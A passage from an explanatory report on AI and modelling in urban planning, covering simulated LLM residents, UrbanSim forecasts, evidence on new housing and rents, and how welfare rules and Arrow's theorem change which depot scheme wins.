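3. In each of four neighbourhoods, 50 residents comment on the plan while the others receive a summary. Some listeners and speakers then swap places, for three rounds in all. Planners call this a fishbowl discussion.
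4. The simulated planner revises the plan.

The main score, called satisfaction, is the average share of a resident's listed needs that are within 500 metres of home. In the Huilongguan district, the system scored 0.787, compared with 0.708 for the best alternative, an optimiser that learns a layout from a reward, and about 0.65 for a team of professional planners. When residents commented without hearing one another, satisfaction and a similar score for disadvantaged groups fell by about 4% to 6%.

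The win over the professional planners means less than it seems, because no actual residents rated the plans. The score measures how well each plan met the software's own list of wishes, which the planners did not have when they drew their layouts.

The system also avoids the hardest part of a case like the depot, because none of its simulated residents is waiting for a home. Existing homes stay where they are, and none of the eight available land uses is housing, so the residents can disagree about uses such as clinics and parks but not about new homes. Zhou and Jin acknowledge that they left out land ownership and development costs, which could make a popular plan impossible to build.

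*LiPUP-MA*, a later system by Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), lets simulated residents try out a plan before commenting on it. The residents go about a simulated day and, after each trip, comment on the place they left, the place they reached and the journey. A simulated planner looks for areas with many complaints, checks maps and distances, tries a change, and keeps or reverses it. The residents then try out the new plan, and the cycle runs three times.

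Ni and colleagues tested the system on one area of Beijing and one of Berlin. They compared it with the original layout, random changes, two optimisers and a version of Zhou and Jin's method.

| | Original layout | Best rival | After three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in average travel distance, Beijing | – | 11% | 19% |
| Cut in average travel distance, Berlin | – | 6% | 14% |
| Simulated satisfaction out of 5, Beijing | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.69 |
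| Simulated satisfaction out of 5, Berlin | 2.57 | 2.91 | 3.12 |

When the researchers randomly attached each comment to the wrong area, the plans were worse, so the planner was using what the comments said. But simulated people took the trips and gave the satisfaction scores, and human reviewers checked the scoring only by reading simulated material. The researchers accept that the method's practical value depends on how accurately the simulation models people's lives, and suggest comparing it with real surveys.

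Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, simulated a vote among Chicago residents, with one agent representing each of the city's 77 community areas. The agents ranked their favourites among 27 combinations of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee. The researchers compared the winners with the policies selected using a conventional travel model, which estimates how each policy affects travellers. They had no real vote for comparison. Some agreement was to be expected, because the agents received travel times and costs from that same model.

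With GPT-4o simulating the residents, a policy with a 75-cent fare, a 50-cent driver fee and a 1% sales tax won all ten rounds. With Claude 3.5, a policy with a 0.5% tax won six rounds and the first policy won four. A city relying on this vote could therefore have halved its transport tax by switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5. The travel model's best policies had a 1.5% tax, whether the aim was to maximise the total benefit or to help the worst-off traveller.

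### Less variety than real people

Yan and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely the votes were spread. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular policies that would produce the same spread. This number was about 7 of the 27 policies when GPT-4o represented 77 communities, and about 16 for Claude 3.5. When GPT-4o played only an average Chicagoan, it was about 6, so representing 77 communities added very little variety to GPT-4o's votes.

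In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as respondents to a large American election survey and rate social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less and often got the links between people's characteristics and their opinions wrong. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later. In a 2025 study of 16 demographic identities, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that models understated the differences within groups. The models' answers could also resemble what outsiders think a group believes more than what its members say.

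This can happen with the depot survey, in which 25% of owners and 70% of renters favour at least 120 homes. If each simulated resident gives the most likely answer for their group, every owner says no and every renter says yes. Since owners make up 60% of resident households, simulated support is 40%, close to the survey's weighted figure of 43%. But assuming the survey percentages hold for all households, the simulation leaves out the 75 owner households in favour and the 60 renter households against. Those households may have the most informative reasons.

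Real systems add details such as age and family size, which restores some variety. In *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning*, Gao, Xu and Dao (2024) gave simulated people details from interviews around Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made the simulated opinions more distinct. Joon Sung Park and colleagues went further in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), building each agent from a two-hour interview with an American. The agents matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

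That is impressive, but it depends on interviewing the person first. It helps least with people the council has never reached, and if someone has already given a two-hour interview, the council could simply ask them about the depot. A more relevant test for planning compares simulated and real answers to questions about housing. *HugAgent* (2025) includes a survey designed for this purpose, which asks US residents about their rent, tenure, family and travel, and then about upzoning (allowing denser building).

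### Finding overlooked objections

Supporters of simulated residents can accept all this and still defend a narrower use. Gao and colleagues argue that simulated discussions let decision-makers anticipate concerns and revise a proposal before publishing it. *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024) similarly proposes using them to "generate potential opinions".

An objection can be useful even if it isn't representative. Suppose a simulated night-shift worker complains that option C would close the only lit path from the station. An officer can check the drawings in a few minutes, so little time is lost if the complaint is wrong. If it is right, the architect can move a fence, whether 2% or 40% of residents would have raised the problem.

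Models may mostly produce objections that planners already expect, because those are the most common in their training text. The renter's step-free path, for example, matters because of a kerb, a slope and the position of a health centre, details that may not appear in any document. None of the planning and transport studies described here measured how many valid objections the simulated residents raised that professionals had missed. Asking a model to list who might lose from the scheme, and how, might work just as well as simulating a thousand residents.

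A council could therefore reasonably use simulated residents before a consultation to look for design faults, test the wording of a survey or find groups it forgot to invite. Officers should check each point from the simulation against the drawings or with someone in the relevant group. The record should label these points as software-generated and not include the number of simulated residents who raised them.

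The evidence does not support using simulated residents to estimate how many people favour a scheme, to choose between A, B and C, or to claim that a group has accepted a compromise. Simulated residents also cannot replace legally required consultation. The council will be most tempted to simulate waiting households, because so few of them comment. But if it bases its agents on a census of the district, as Zhou and Jin did, waiting households who live elsewhere will have no agents. If it adds agents for them, whoever decides how many to add and writes their profiles can determine the result of the agents' vote.

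## Forecasting consequences and choosing what to measure

Comments and surveys show what people want or fear from a scheme. Since the 1960s, planners have used computer models to forecast whether the scheme would have those effects. A planning support system takes an option, such as 260 homes on the depot, and produces figures for rents, car trips or open land. Someone has to choose which figures it produces and what to compare them with, and those choices can make a forecast favour one party before anyone starts weighing interests.

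### How UrbanSim turns a plan into numbers

UrbanSim is an open-source system that the American planner Paul Waddell and collaborators have distributed since 1998. Borning, Friedman and Kahn, in *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, describe its purpose as helping citizens and local governments make better-informed decisions about major transport and land-use questions. The user enters a plan, such as a rail line or a change of zoning, along with data on the region's households, jobs and buildings. The model then runs forward 20 to 30 years. In a typical version, each simulated year has five steps:

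1. The model adds or removes households and jobs to match an outside forecast for the whole region.
2. Some households and firms decide to move, at rates estimated from past data.
3. Each mover compares a sample of vacant homes or premises and picks one.
4. Developers compare likely prices with the cost of land and construction, and build where zoning allows it and the profit is high enough.
5. Prices rise where demand is strong and fall where space stays empty.

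A separate travel model supplies journey times, which change as homes and jobs move.

In the third step, the model gives each vacant home *i* a score *V* based on its price, size, access to jobs and similar features. The chance that a household picks it is

P(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*V*) over all the homes compared

If two flats score 1 and 0, the household has a 73% chance of choosing the first, from 2.72 / (2.72 + 1). The software picks at random using these probabilities, so two runs of the same plan give slightly different results. In a region of a million people, the effect of one site with 260 homes could be smaller than the difference between runs. UrbanSim is therefore better suited to a regional plan or a rail line than to a single planning application.

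Analysts estimate the components of the score from people's past moves, which reflect what people could afford as well as what they wanted. If poorer families have mostly rented beside main roads, the model will predict that they will do so again. This doesn't mean they prefer to live near traffic.

For every simulated year, UrbanSim produces indicators, which are measured quantities such as population density in each neighbourhood or the ratio of car trips to bus trips. By 2008 planners in Houston were using the system in their regular work, according to *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008). UrbanSim's developers released its latest version in September 2026, and ready-made models now exist for 400 US metropolitan areas.

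### Why planners left earlier models unused

Batty (2001) argues in *Models in planning* that urban models arrived in the 1960s as much because computers could handle large data sets as because of any fundamental change in how people understood cities. San Francisco invested $500,000 in a model for a federal renewal programme, then effectively abandoned it. In *Problems in Urban Modeling*, DeLeon (1973) describes Garry Brewer's book, which criticises that model and a similar one for Pittsburgh on practical, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds.

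The American planner Douglass Lee made the best-known attack on the models in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973). Lee argued that the models had met none of the general goals set for them, and that planners could either get the same information more cheaply or ask a more useful question. He listed seven "sins". The models were meant to explain too much at once, yet their results were too coarse for real decisions. They needed enormous amounts of data, did not behave as their builders claimed, and were too complicated for anyone to follow. They also had computing errors and cost too much. Lee recommended simple, transparent models, each built for a particular policy problem.

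Cheaper computing has since resolved some of these complaints, but many planners still did not use the tools. In a survey of specialists published in 2005, Guido Vonk, Stan Geertman and Paul Schot found that planners often did not know what the tools could do, had little experience with them and did not intend to start using them. Marco te Brömmelstroet later found that Dutch transport and land-use planners considered many of the tools opaque and hard to fit into their work. *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, a 2014 commentary, was still subtitled "are we beyond the seven sins?"

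A planning assistant could make an unfamiliar forecasting model easier to use, because an officer can ask for a rent forecast in plain English. But the forecast is even more opaque if the officer receives a figure without seeing the model, its data or its assumptions.

### Five choices that come before any weighing

The study boundary determines whose gains and losses enter the forecast. Suppose 200 of the people who would move into option C work in the town and now drive 15 km each way, but would drive only 2 km each way from the depot. A traffic study of the surrounding streets would count 800 km of new driving a day, while a regional study would find a net reduction of 5,200 km a day. UrbanSim's first step also sets a boundary. If the outside forecast fixes the region's population, building more homes in the model cannot attract anyone from outside the region, however many people want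 to move there.

Every forecast also needs a baseline, usually called "do nothing", which describes what would happen without the scheme. If the owner could reopen the depot without new permission, doing nothing might mean lorries at six in the morning, and all three schemes would look quieter against that baseline than against an empty site. The baseline matters for rents too. Suppose a flat near the depot costs £1,000 a month and would cost £1,100 in five years if nobody built anything. If option C made its rent 6% lower than that, the tenant would pay £1,034. That is £34 more than now, but an economist could still correctly report that C had lowered the rent, because the comparison is with £1,100.

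Brooklyn shows how easy it is to confuse a change in rents over time with the effect of new building on rents. *Brooklyn Is Building Most New Apartments in US* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that developers there expect to complete 13,011 apartments this year, 37% more than last year, yet rents have stayed above $4,000 since February, a record for the borough. This does not show that building failed to hold rents down, because nobody can observe what rents would have been without the new apartments.

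A short time horizon favours people who mind the disruption of construction. Two years of construction noise take up 40% of a five-year forecast but about 3% of a 60-year one, before any discounting of later benefits. However, the later figures in a long forecast depend more on assumptions than on evidence.

An average can hide losses to some households. If rents fell by £40 for 150 of the depot's renter households and rose by £60 for the other 50, the average renter would save £15, and a report that gave only the average would describe a benefit to renters. *Engaging and Informing Citizens with Household Indicators* (Davis, 2008) describes a web tool designed to present UrbanSim results for a single household, partly because people find totals such as minutes of vehicle delay hard to compare with their own experience.

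An effect with no indicator is absent from the results, however much people care about it. Before the UrbanSim team asked outside groups what they needed, the system had 41 documented indicators, of which 23 concerned land use and real estate and none measured environmental effects. This was because emissions depend on car travel, and the separate travel model was hard to connect. But a council comparing plans would still have received detailed figures on land and none on greenhouse gases.

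### Keeping facts and advocacy apart

UrbanSim's designers addressed these problems with value-sensitive design, a method in which designers consider human values throughout a project, including those of people who never use the system but are affected by it. In *Informing public deliberation* (2005), Borning, Friedman and colleagues first described their approach to indicators, which was intended for users who fundamentally disagree with one another.

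It was modeled on the pamphlet that Washington State publishes for voters before a referendum. The attorney general writes a factual description of each proposal, and its supporters and opponents write signed arguments. Friedman and colleagues argue that separating description from persuasion is useful even if the separation is imperfect. They don't claim that the factual part is perfectly neutral, and they point out that people often sue over the official titles.

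In UrbanSim, each indicator has a page of technical documentation with a definition, advice on interpreting the results, the code that calculates the indicator and tests of that code. Outside organisations have their own pages, called indicator perspectives, where they explain which indicators they consider important and which direction of change they count as an improvement. The first three came from an environmental group, a county government and an association of estate agents.

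Northwest Environment Watch wrote about the costs of sprawl and linked to two indicators, population density and the share of people living in compact neighbourhoods. The Washington Association of Realtors argued that a region needs enough land for housing, and linked to the acres of vacant land available for development. A plan to fill the vacant land with flats could therefore look good on the first organisation's indicators and bad on the second's, even though both would be using the same forecast. King County listed its land-use indicators and stated the result its adopted policies aimed for.

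The groups could also ask for new indicators. The team set priorities by looking for gaps in a list of things people value about cities, considering what its partners wanted, and checking cost and available data. It did not decide by majority vote, because an issue such as wheelchair access can be morally important while affecting few people. It added 13 indicators, eight on transport, four on the environment and one on compact neighbourhoods, bringing the total to 54.

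To evaluate the design, the team interviewed 20 residents of four Seattle neighbourhoods for 90 minutes each. The residents used each part of the system and then judged the parts separately and together.

| Share of residents who agreed | Technical pages | Perspectives | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is informative | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| It is useful for supporting diverse opinions | 85% | 83% | 100% |
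| It is useful for advocating certain views | 71% | 94% | 89% |
| It is useful for the democratic process | 70% | 89% | 89% |
| It would be all right as the only information on indicators | 20% | 25% | 55% |

The whole system did better than either part used alone, which supports publishing both. But 55% is only 11 of 20 people, and the other nine either objected or were unsure. Some participants wanted a way to comment, or better access for less organised groups. Half had studied beyond a first degree, and none was using the system for a real decision. The interviews measured whether people thought the system was fair, which could differ from whether it was fair.

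Seventy-one per cent also considered the technical pages useful for advocacy, which surprised the researchers. Some participants explained that people need facts to argue for a view. Even a neutral description of density helps whoever wants to talk about density, which is a good reason to let every party help choose the indicators.

No group in the trial spoke mainly for renters or people waiting for homes. The researchers had preferred organisations with published views on which trends mattered, and they wrote the first draft of all three perspectives from that material. A council that used the same method for the depot would have to give more help to people with no organisation and no published views.

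### Does new housing raise or lower nearby rents?

New homes add to supply, which holds nearby rents down. They may also push rents up by bringing shops and richer neighbours, or by leading landlords to think the area is in demand. Economists call these the supply effect and the amenity effect.

Comparing rents near new buildings with rents elsewhere would not show how the buildings affect rents, because developers prefer places where rents are already rising. *Supply Shock Versus Demand Shock* (Asquith, Mast and Reed, 2020) studied 92 large buildings in low-income parts of 11 US cities. The researchers compared rents within 250 metres of each building with rents 250 to 600 metres away, reasoning that chance largely determines which plot in a neighbourhood becomes available. They also compared areas around buildings finished in 2015 and 2016 with areas where a similar building opened in 2019,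 after their rent data ended.

Pennington (2021), in *Does Building New Housing Cause Displacement?*, used serious fires in San Francisco to study new construction, because a fire makes construction on a plot far more likely but is unrelated to earlier rent trends. NYU Furman Center's *A Summary of Supply Skepticism Revisited* (2023) describes three more studies that used chance differences in timing or changes in policy. Li used the completion dates of new towers in New York, Mense used weather delays in Germany, and Singh and Baldomero-Quintana used a rush to build in New York before a tax break became less generous.

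Damiano and Frenier (2020), in *Build Baby Build?*, compared existing buildings near new ones in Minneapolis with those farther away, without a similar chance event to rely on. They analysed cheap and expensive buildings separately.

| Study | Effect on nearby rents overall | Evidence on cheaper homes or poorer residents |
|---|---|---|
| Asquith and colleagues, 11 US cities | 5–7% lower within 250 m | More people moved in from very poor areas |
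| Pennington, San Francisco | 1.2–2.3% lower within 500 m | Renters' risk of moving to a poorer area fell by 17% |
| Li, New York | 1% lower per 10% more homes within 500 feet | No significant change in low-rent buildings |
| Mense, Germany | 0.2% lower per 1% more new housing | Cheaper flats also became less expensive |
| Singh and Baldomero-Quintana, New York | 1.8% higher per 1% more rental homes within 150 m | Rents rose in poorer areas and fell in richer ones |
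| Damiano and Frenier, Minneapolis | No significant change | 4.4% higher in the cheapest buildings |

The Minneapolis figure comes from the later, peer-reviewed version, which also found rents 1.7% lower in the most expensive buildings, according to NLIHC's *Impact of New Construction on Rents Depends on Quality of Existing Housing* (2026). The 2020 draft estimated a 6.6% rent increase in the cheapest third of the market, based on just over 30 existing low-rent buildings near new ones.

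Most of the evidence therefore points to lower rents near new buildings on average, and most of the disagreement is about the cheapest homes. The results may conflict less than they appear to. Asquith and colleagues used online listings that averaged $1,790 a month near the new buildings, while the census figure for the same neighbourhoods was $1,165, so their data mostly cover more expensive flats. Rents could have fallen for those flats while rising in cheaper buildings, as in Minneapolis. The German results and the arrivals from very poor areas are evidence against that explanation.

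Each side's evidence has other limits. The New York tax-break study covers the Great Recession, which may have been unusual. The 11-city study followed rents for only three years and left out buildings close to other recent ones. When the researchers added richer neighbourhoods, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Pennington found that plots within 100 metres of new market-rate homes were about 30% more likely to gentrify, meaning that richer people replaced poorer ones, even though fewer renters had to leave. A resident who wants to stay could see that result as good news, while one who wants the street to stay the same could see it as bad.

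Reviewers of the evidence on how new housing affects rents disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Been, Ellen and O'Regan (2025), in *Supply Skepticism Revisited*, conclude that more housing lowers rents or slows their growth across a region, and "in some circumstances" nearby as well. Damiano (2025), in *Supply Skepticism or Supply Realism?*, accepts that new supply can affect rents but argues that the benefit to poorer renters may be small, and that rents in lower-quality housing may rise in the short run.

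Raleigh, North Carolina, changed its housing rules, and its rents fell by 15% after inflation between 2022 and 2025 (Eanes, 2026, *Raleigh's housing reforms have brought down rents, study finds*). This citywide figure matters to a household looking for a flat anywhere in town, but it does not show what happened to tenants next door to a new block.

An assistant forecasting rents near the depot should not multiply one of these ratios by the number of new homes. Option C would add 260 homes beside about 500, an increase of 52%. Li's ratio would then give a fall of about 5%, while Singh and Baldomero-Quintana's would give a rise of 94%, which is hardly credible. The assistant could instead write:

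Studies of US and German cities mostly found that rents near new market-rate buildings were lower than they would otherwise have been, by about 1% to 7% in two leading US studies. Two studies found rent increases in cheaper buildings or poorer areas, including a rise of about 4% in the cheapest buildings in Minneapolis. None of this research covers an English town. About 50 of the 200 renter households near the depot live in the cheapest homes.

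The assistant should not give a midpoint. Averaging a 7% fall and a 4% rise gives a 1.5% fall, which would probably be wrong for tenants in both expensive and cheap flats.

### How much evidence is enough?

The committee will still want to know whether to treat higher rents in the cheapest homes as a real risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone cannot settle such a question. No hypothesis is completely certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

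For the depot, the two mistakes hurt different people. If the assistant warns of a rent rise that would not have happened, councillors may refuse option C, and waiting households would lose those homes. If it gives no warning and rents do rise, tenants in the cheapest flats pay more and some may have to leave.

Let *F* be the harm from a false warning, *M* the harm from missing a real rise, and *p* the probability that rents will rise. Warning does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

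*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a rise and giving a false warning are equally harmful, the assistant should warn when the probability of a rise is above 50%. The threshold falls to 20% if missing a rise is four times as bad, and goes up to 80% if a false warning is four times as bad. Two assistants could both estimate the probability at 40% and still differ on whether to warn, because one gives more weight to current tenants and the other to waiting households.

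An assistant can make this choice without anyone noticing, simply by following a statistical convention. Suppose a local study finds that rents in the cheapest homes rose by 4%, with a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points. The range includes zero, so an assistant using the usual 95% rule would report "no significant effect". At 80% confidence the margin shrinks to about 3.3 points, and the same assistant would report a rise. The stricter rule makes false warnings less likely, so here it favours building the homes. If the claim were instead that new housing lowers rents, the people who want to build would need strong evidence to meet the same rule.

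The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let the decision-maker choose a threshold. This is good advice for a planning assistant, and the reason for giving the committee a range. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that giving a probability still means accepting that the probability is correct.

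Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In dioxin research, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours, well before anyone calculated a probability. Someone reviewing rent studies makes similar decisions. An assistant that accepts only studies with a natural experiment will drop the Minneapolis results, which give the clearest warning for the cheapest homes, but it will lose much of the evidence that rents fall if it instead accepts only studies with separate figures for cheap buildings.

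Those rules may be reasonable, but the council should approve them before it knows how they affect the answer. The council can also set the thresholds for words such as "likely", and forbid the assistant from writing "no effect" when the evidence is too weak to rule out a harmful effect.

### Choosing indicators with each party

For the depot, the council could choose its indicators in six steps, before anyone runs a forecast:

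1. Ask each party on the list what it would notice if a scheme went well or badly. For parties without a representative, ask the person or organisation appointed to write their case.
2. Turn each answer into something measurable, and ask the party whether the measure captures its concern.
3. Fix the boundary, baseline and time horizon for each indicator, and have the parties comment on them.
4. Decide how to report people who lose, for example by giving results for the cheapest quarter of rented homes as well as the average.
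5. Write a technical page for each indicator, and let each party add a short signed statement about why it matters.
6. Record every concern that has no indicator, who raised it and why the council left it out.

The first five steps might produce a list that begins like this:

| Party | Concern | Indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Winter light | Hours of sun in each garden on 21 December | Whether anyone uses the garden then |
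| Renters | Having to move | Rent change in the cheapest quarter of nearby homes | Landlords who sell or evict |
| Waiting households | An affordable home | Homes by size that a household on the local median income could rent | Households with less than the median |
| Later residents | Summer heat | Hours above 26°C in the hottest flats | How people will cool their homes in 2080 |

A party may ask for an indicator because it expects a favourable result. That is acceptable if other parties can do the same and nobody can remove an indicator after seeing the figures. Too many indicators can mislead, since three measures of traffic can make traffic look three times as important. The council can group measures of the same concern and keep the full list for anyone who wants to check it.

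The record of omissions should give a specific reason for each one. An officer who reads "no data on how often children use the depot wall for football" knows to go and look. "Not material" would be a legal judgment, so someone should sign it. If a concern is real but nobody can measure it, such as neighbours' fear that they will no longer know the people on their street, the assistant should describe it in the report beside the figures, without inventing a score.

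## Combining conflicting interests, or declining to combine them

Once an assistant has forecast the effects on each party, it can report them separately or combine them into one ranking of the options. Combining them requires a welfare rule, which is a formula for turning several groups' scores into a single ranking. For the depot, common welfare rules produce different top choices from the same scores.

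### Four rules and three winners

In this table, *n* is the number of households in a group and *s* is the group's average score.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over residents | sum of *n* × *s* for owners and renters / 500 | 78 | 59 | 32 | A |
| Average over all households | sum of *n* × *s* for all three groups / 900 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 55.6 | C |
| Worst-off group | lowest *s* | 15 | 45 | 20 | B |
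| Product | the three values of *s* multiplied together | 81,000 | 160,875 | 85,000 | B |

The two averages use the same formula, but only one includes the waiting households. Including them changes the result from the park to the densest scheme.

An average counts a point equally whoever receives it, which its supporters see as equal respect for every household. Critics object that large gains for some people can then outweigh severe losses for others. C has the highest average across all 900 households but leaves owners at 20 points.

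The worst-off rule, often called maximin, protects against that. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of it for the basic institutions of a society, not for choosing a scheme for one site. The rule's weakness is that it ignores how many people are affected. It would still pick B if 4,000 waiting households would each gain 40 points from C.

Ranking options by the product of people's utilities favours balanced results without considering only the worst-off. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first option has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

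Multiplying group scores can make the winner depend on how people are divided into groups, a flaw that is easy to miss. Suppose an officer lists the owners as three groups, one for each street, all with the same scores as before. The owners' score now enters the product three times, so A wins with about 656 million to B's roughly 487 million, even though the site and the people are unchanged. Multiplying one score per household, instead of one per group, fixes this, and B wins again.

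A council can also choose how much priority to give people who are badly off. One way is to replace each score *s* with *s*^(1 − *e*) before averaging, where *e* is at least 0 and below 1. Setting *e* to 0 gives the ordinary average, and a higher *e* gives more weight to points gained by people with low scores. C wins until *e* reaches about 0.35, and B wins above that, so an analyst who changes *e* from 0.3 to 0.4 on a settings page changes the result from 260 homes to 120.

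### How much one waiting household counts

Let *w* be the weight of a waiting household, where a resident household has a weight of 1. Each option's total is then:

- A: 39,000 + 6,000*w*
- B: 29,500 + 18,000*w*
- C: 16,000 + 34,000*w*

A and B tie when *w* is 9,500 / 12,000, or about 0.79, and B and C tie when it is 13,500 / 16,000, or about 0.84. The top-ranked option changes at these two tipping points. A ranks first below 0.79, C ranks first above 0.84, and B ranks first only in the narrow range between them.

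Setting *w* to 0.75 selects a park with 40 homes and setting it to 0.9 selects 260 homes, though a councillor who wanted to give residents slight priority might consider the two values much the same. No default is neutral either, because setting *w* to 1 favours C, and leaving waiting households out of the data sets it to 0, which favours A.

Changing the size of the group has the same effect as changing its weight. If every household counts equally, A wins with up to 316 waiting households, B with 317 to 337, and C with 338 or more. The count of 400 would probably come from a survey or a housing register, and an error of 20% could change the winner. An assistant should therefore test different counts as well as different weights.

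### The developer's required margin

Unlike a household, which can only object to a scheme, a developer can refuse to build it. Software usually accounts for this with a viability constraint, which removes every option below a required profit margin before ranking the rest. A required margin of 12% removes option A. C then ranks first under the average over all households, while B still ranks first under the worst-off rule. At 15%, only C remains, so it ranks first under every rule.

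The required margin is partly a financial fact, because developers won't build a scheme that returns too little, and permission for a scheme that nobody will build helps no one. But the exact figure is open to argument. Government guidance issued in 2018 suggested that councils assume a return of 15–20% of sales value when they write plans, and the choice of figure within that range can decide some cases.

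Suppose the 120 homes in B would sell for £250,000 each, or £30 million in total. B's 14% margin would then miss a 15% requirement by £300,000. The landowner could cover that by accepting a lower price, or the developer by accepting a slightly smaller profit. A fixed 15% limit rules out both and harms the neighbours instead, because owners and renters both do worse under C than under B. An assistant should keep B on the list, state the £300,000 shortfall and say who could cover it.

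### Arrow's theorem and the trouble with rankings

A council could try to avoid these problems by asking people to rank the schemes instead of scoring them. Suppose every household ranks the schemes by its group's average scores.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 owner households | A | B | C |
| 200 renter households | B | A | C |
| 400 waiting households | C | B | A |

Three reasonable ways of counting these rankings produce three different winners. If the option with the most first choices wins, C wins with 400. An instant runoff eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers the renters' votes to A, which then beats C by 500 to 400. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with 1,100 points against 800 each for A and C.

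Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a similar example of circular majority preferences among 23 voters. Most prefer the first option to the second, most prefer the second to the third, and most prefer the third to the first.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. His theorem applies when there are at least three options, and asks four things of a method:

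- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow showed that the only methods meeting all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the result follows one person's strict preferences whatever everyone else wants. Most voting methods violate the last condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the Borda count, for instance, A and C tie at 800 points. If the architect withdraws B, A beats C by 500 to 400, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

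Giving up independence makes the result depend on who writes the list of options. Suppose a layout generator adds two slightly worse copies of A, and every household ranks them just below the original. With five options, a first place earns four points. A now has 2,600 points and B has 2,300, so A wins the Borda count. The developer or resident who runs the generator could do this on purpose, or it could happen by accident if the software tends to produce many versions of one design.

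This matters for assistants built on language models, because companies usually train these models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then using software to fit scores to the answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no limits on how the software assigns scores, this method ranks the answers by their Borda count. A council that trained an assistant on residents' comparisons of planning schemes would therefore be using something close to a Borda count without having voted to do so. The assistant would favour broadly acceptable compromises, and near-copies of a scheme could distort its results. Simple comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel, so a household that slightly prefers A would count as much as one that badly needs C.

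### What comparable scores assume

Scores avoid Arrow's result because they contain more information than rankings. An average compares A with C using only the scores for A and C, so adding or removing B cannot reverse their order. But averaging assumes that a ten-point gain means the same for an owner as for a household waiting for housing.

Arrow thought that comparing different people's welfare in this way "has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The economist Amartya Sen replied that someone ranking social options may be justified in using such comparisons. Sen's view is closer to how people reason. Most of us would say that a family living in one room gains more from a flat than a neighbour loses from a slightly longer shadow. But confidence in a clear case doesn't make the numbers precise enough to tell a weight of 0.79 from one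 of 0.84.

The rules also require different comparisons. Averaging requires comparing the size of gains and losses between groups. The worst-off rule requires determining whether an owner at 20 is worse off than a waiting household at 45. The product depends on where each scale starts. If the waiting households' scale ran from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, their scores would be 115, 145 and 185, and A would have the highest product.

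Software often includes a step called normalising, which can determine this choice without anyone noticing. Normalising rescales each group's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Renters | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Waiting households | 0 | 43 | 100 |
| Average over all 900 | 48 | 58 | 44 |

Normalising the scores changes the winner from C to B. Beforehand, the renters' best and worst options were 15 points apart, while the waiting households' were 70 points apart. Normalising gives those two gaps equal weight. That is reasonable if the council thinks the groups used their scales differently, but wrong if renters have less at stake.

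In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) argues that even when both the levels of scores and the differences between them are comparable, the workable rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

### A planner rewarded for nearby services

Some planning software has a built-in welfare rule, so its users don't have to choose one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns which earn a higher numerical reward. Anything the reward leaves out has no effect on what the program learns.

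Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, used this method to lay out neighbourhoods. Their program places schools, clinics, parks and other land uses on a map one at a time, and receives its reward when the plan is complete:

reward = α × Service + Ecology

Service is the share of five needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that a residential zone can meet within 500 metres, averaged over all the zones. Ecology is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. The weight on services is α. If the program also plans roads, it does so afterwards, with a separate reward for a dense and well-connected network.

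Zheng and colleagues tested the program on two existing neighbourhoods in Beijing. In one, its plan beat the best of eight professional planners by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. The program took under a second to produce a plan, while a person took 50 to 100 minutes. But when the researchers showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans without saying which came from the program, the designers, judging by eye, had no clear preference in most pairs.

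The reward gives places equal weight regardless of how many people live in them. If one zone has 100 residents and all five services, and another has 900 residents and only one service, the average over zones is 0.6, but the average over residents is 0.28. Similarly, the ecology measure gives a hectare of large houses the same weight as a hectare of towers.

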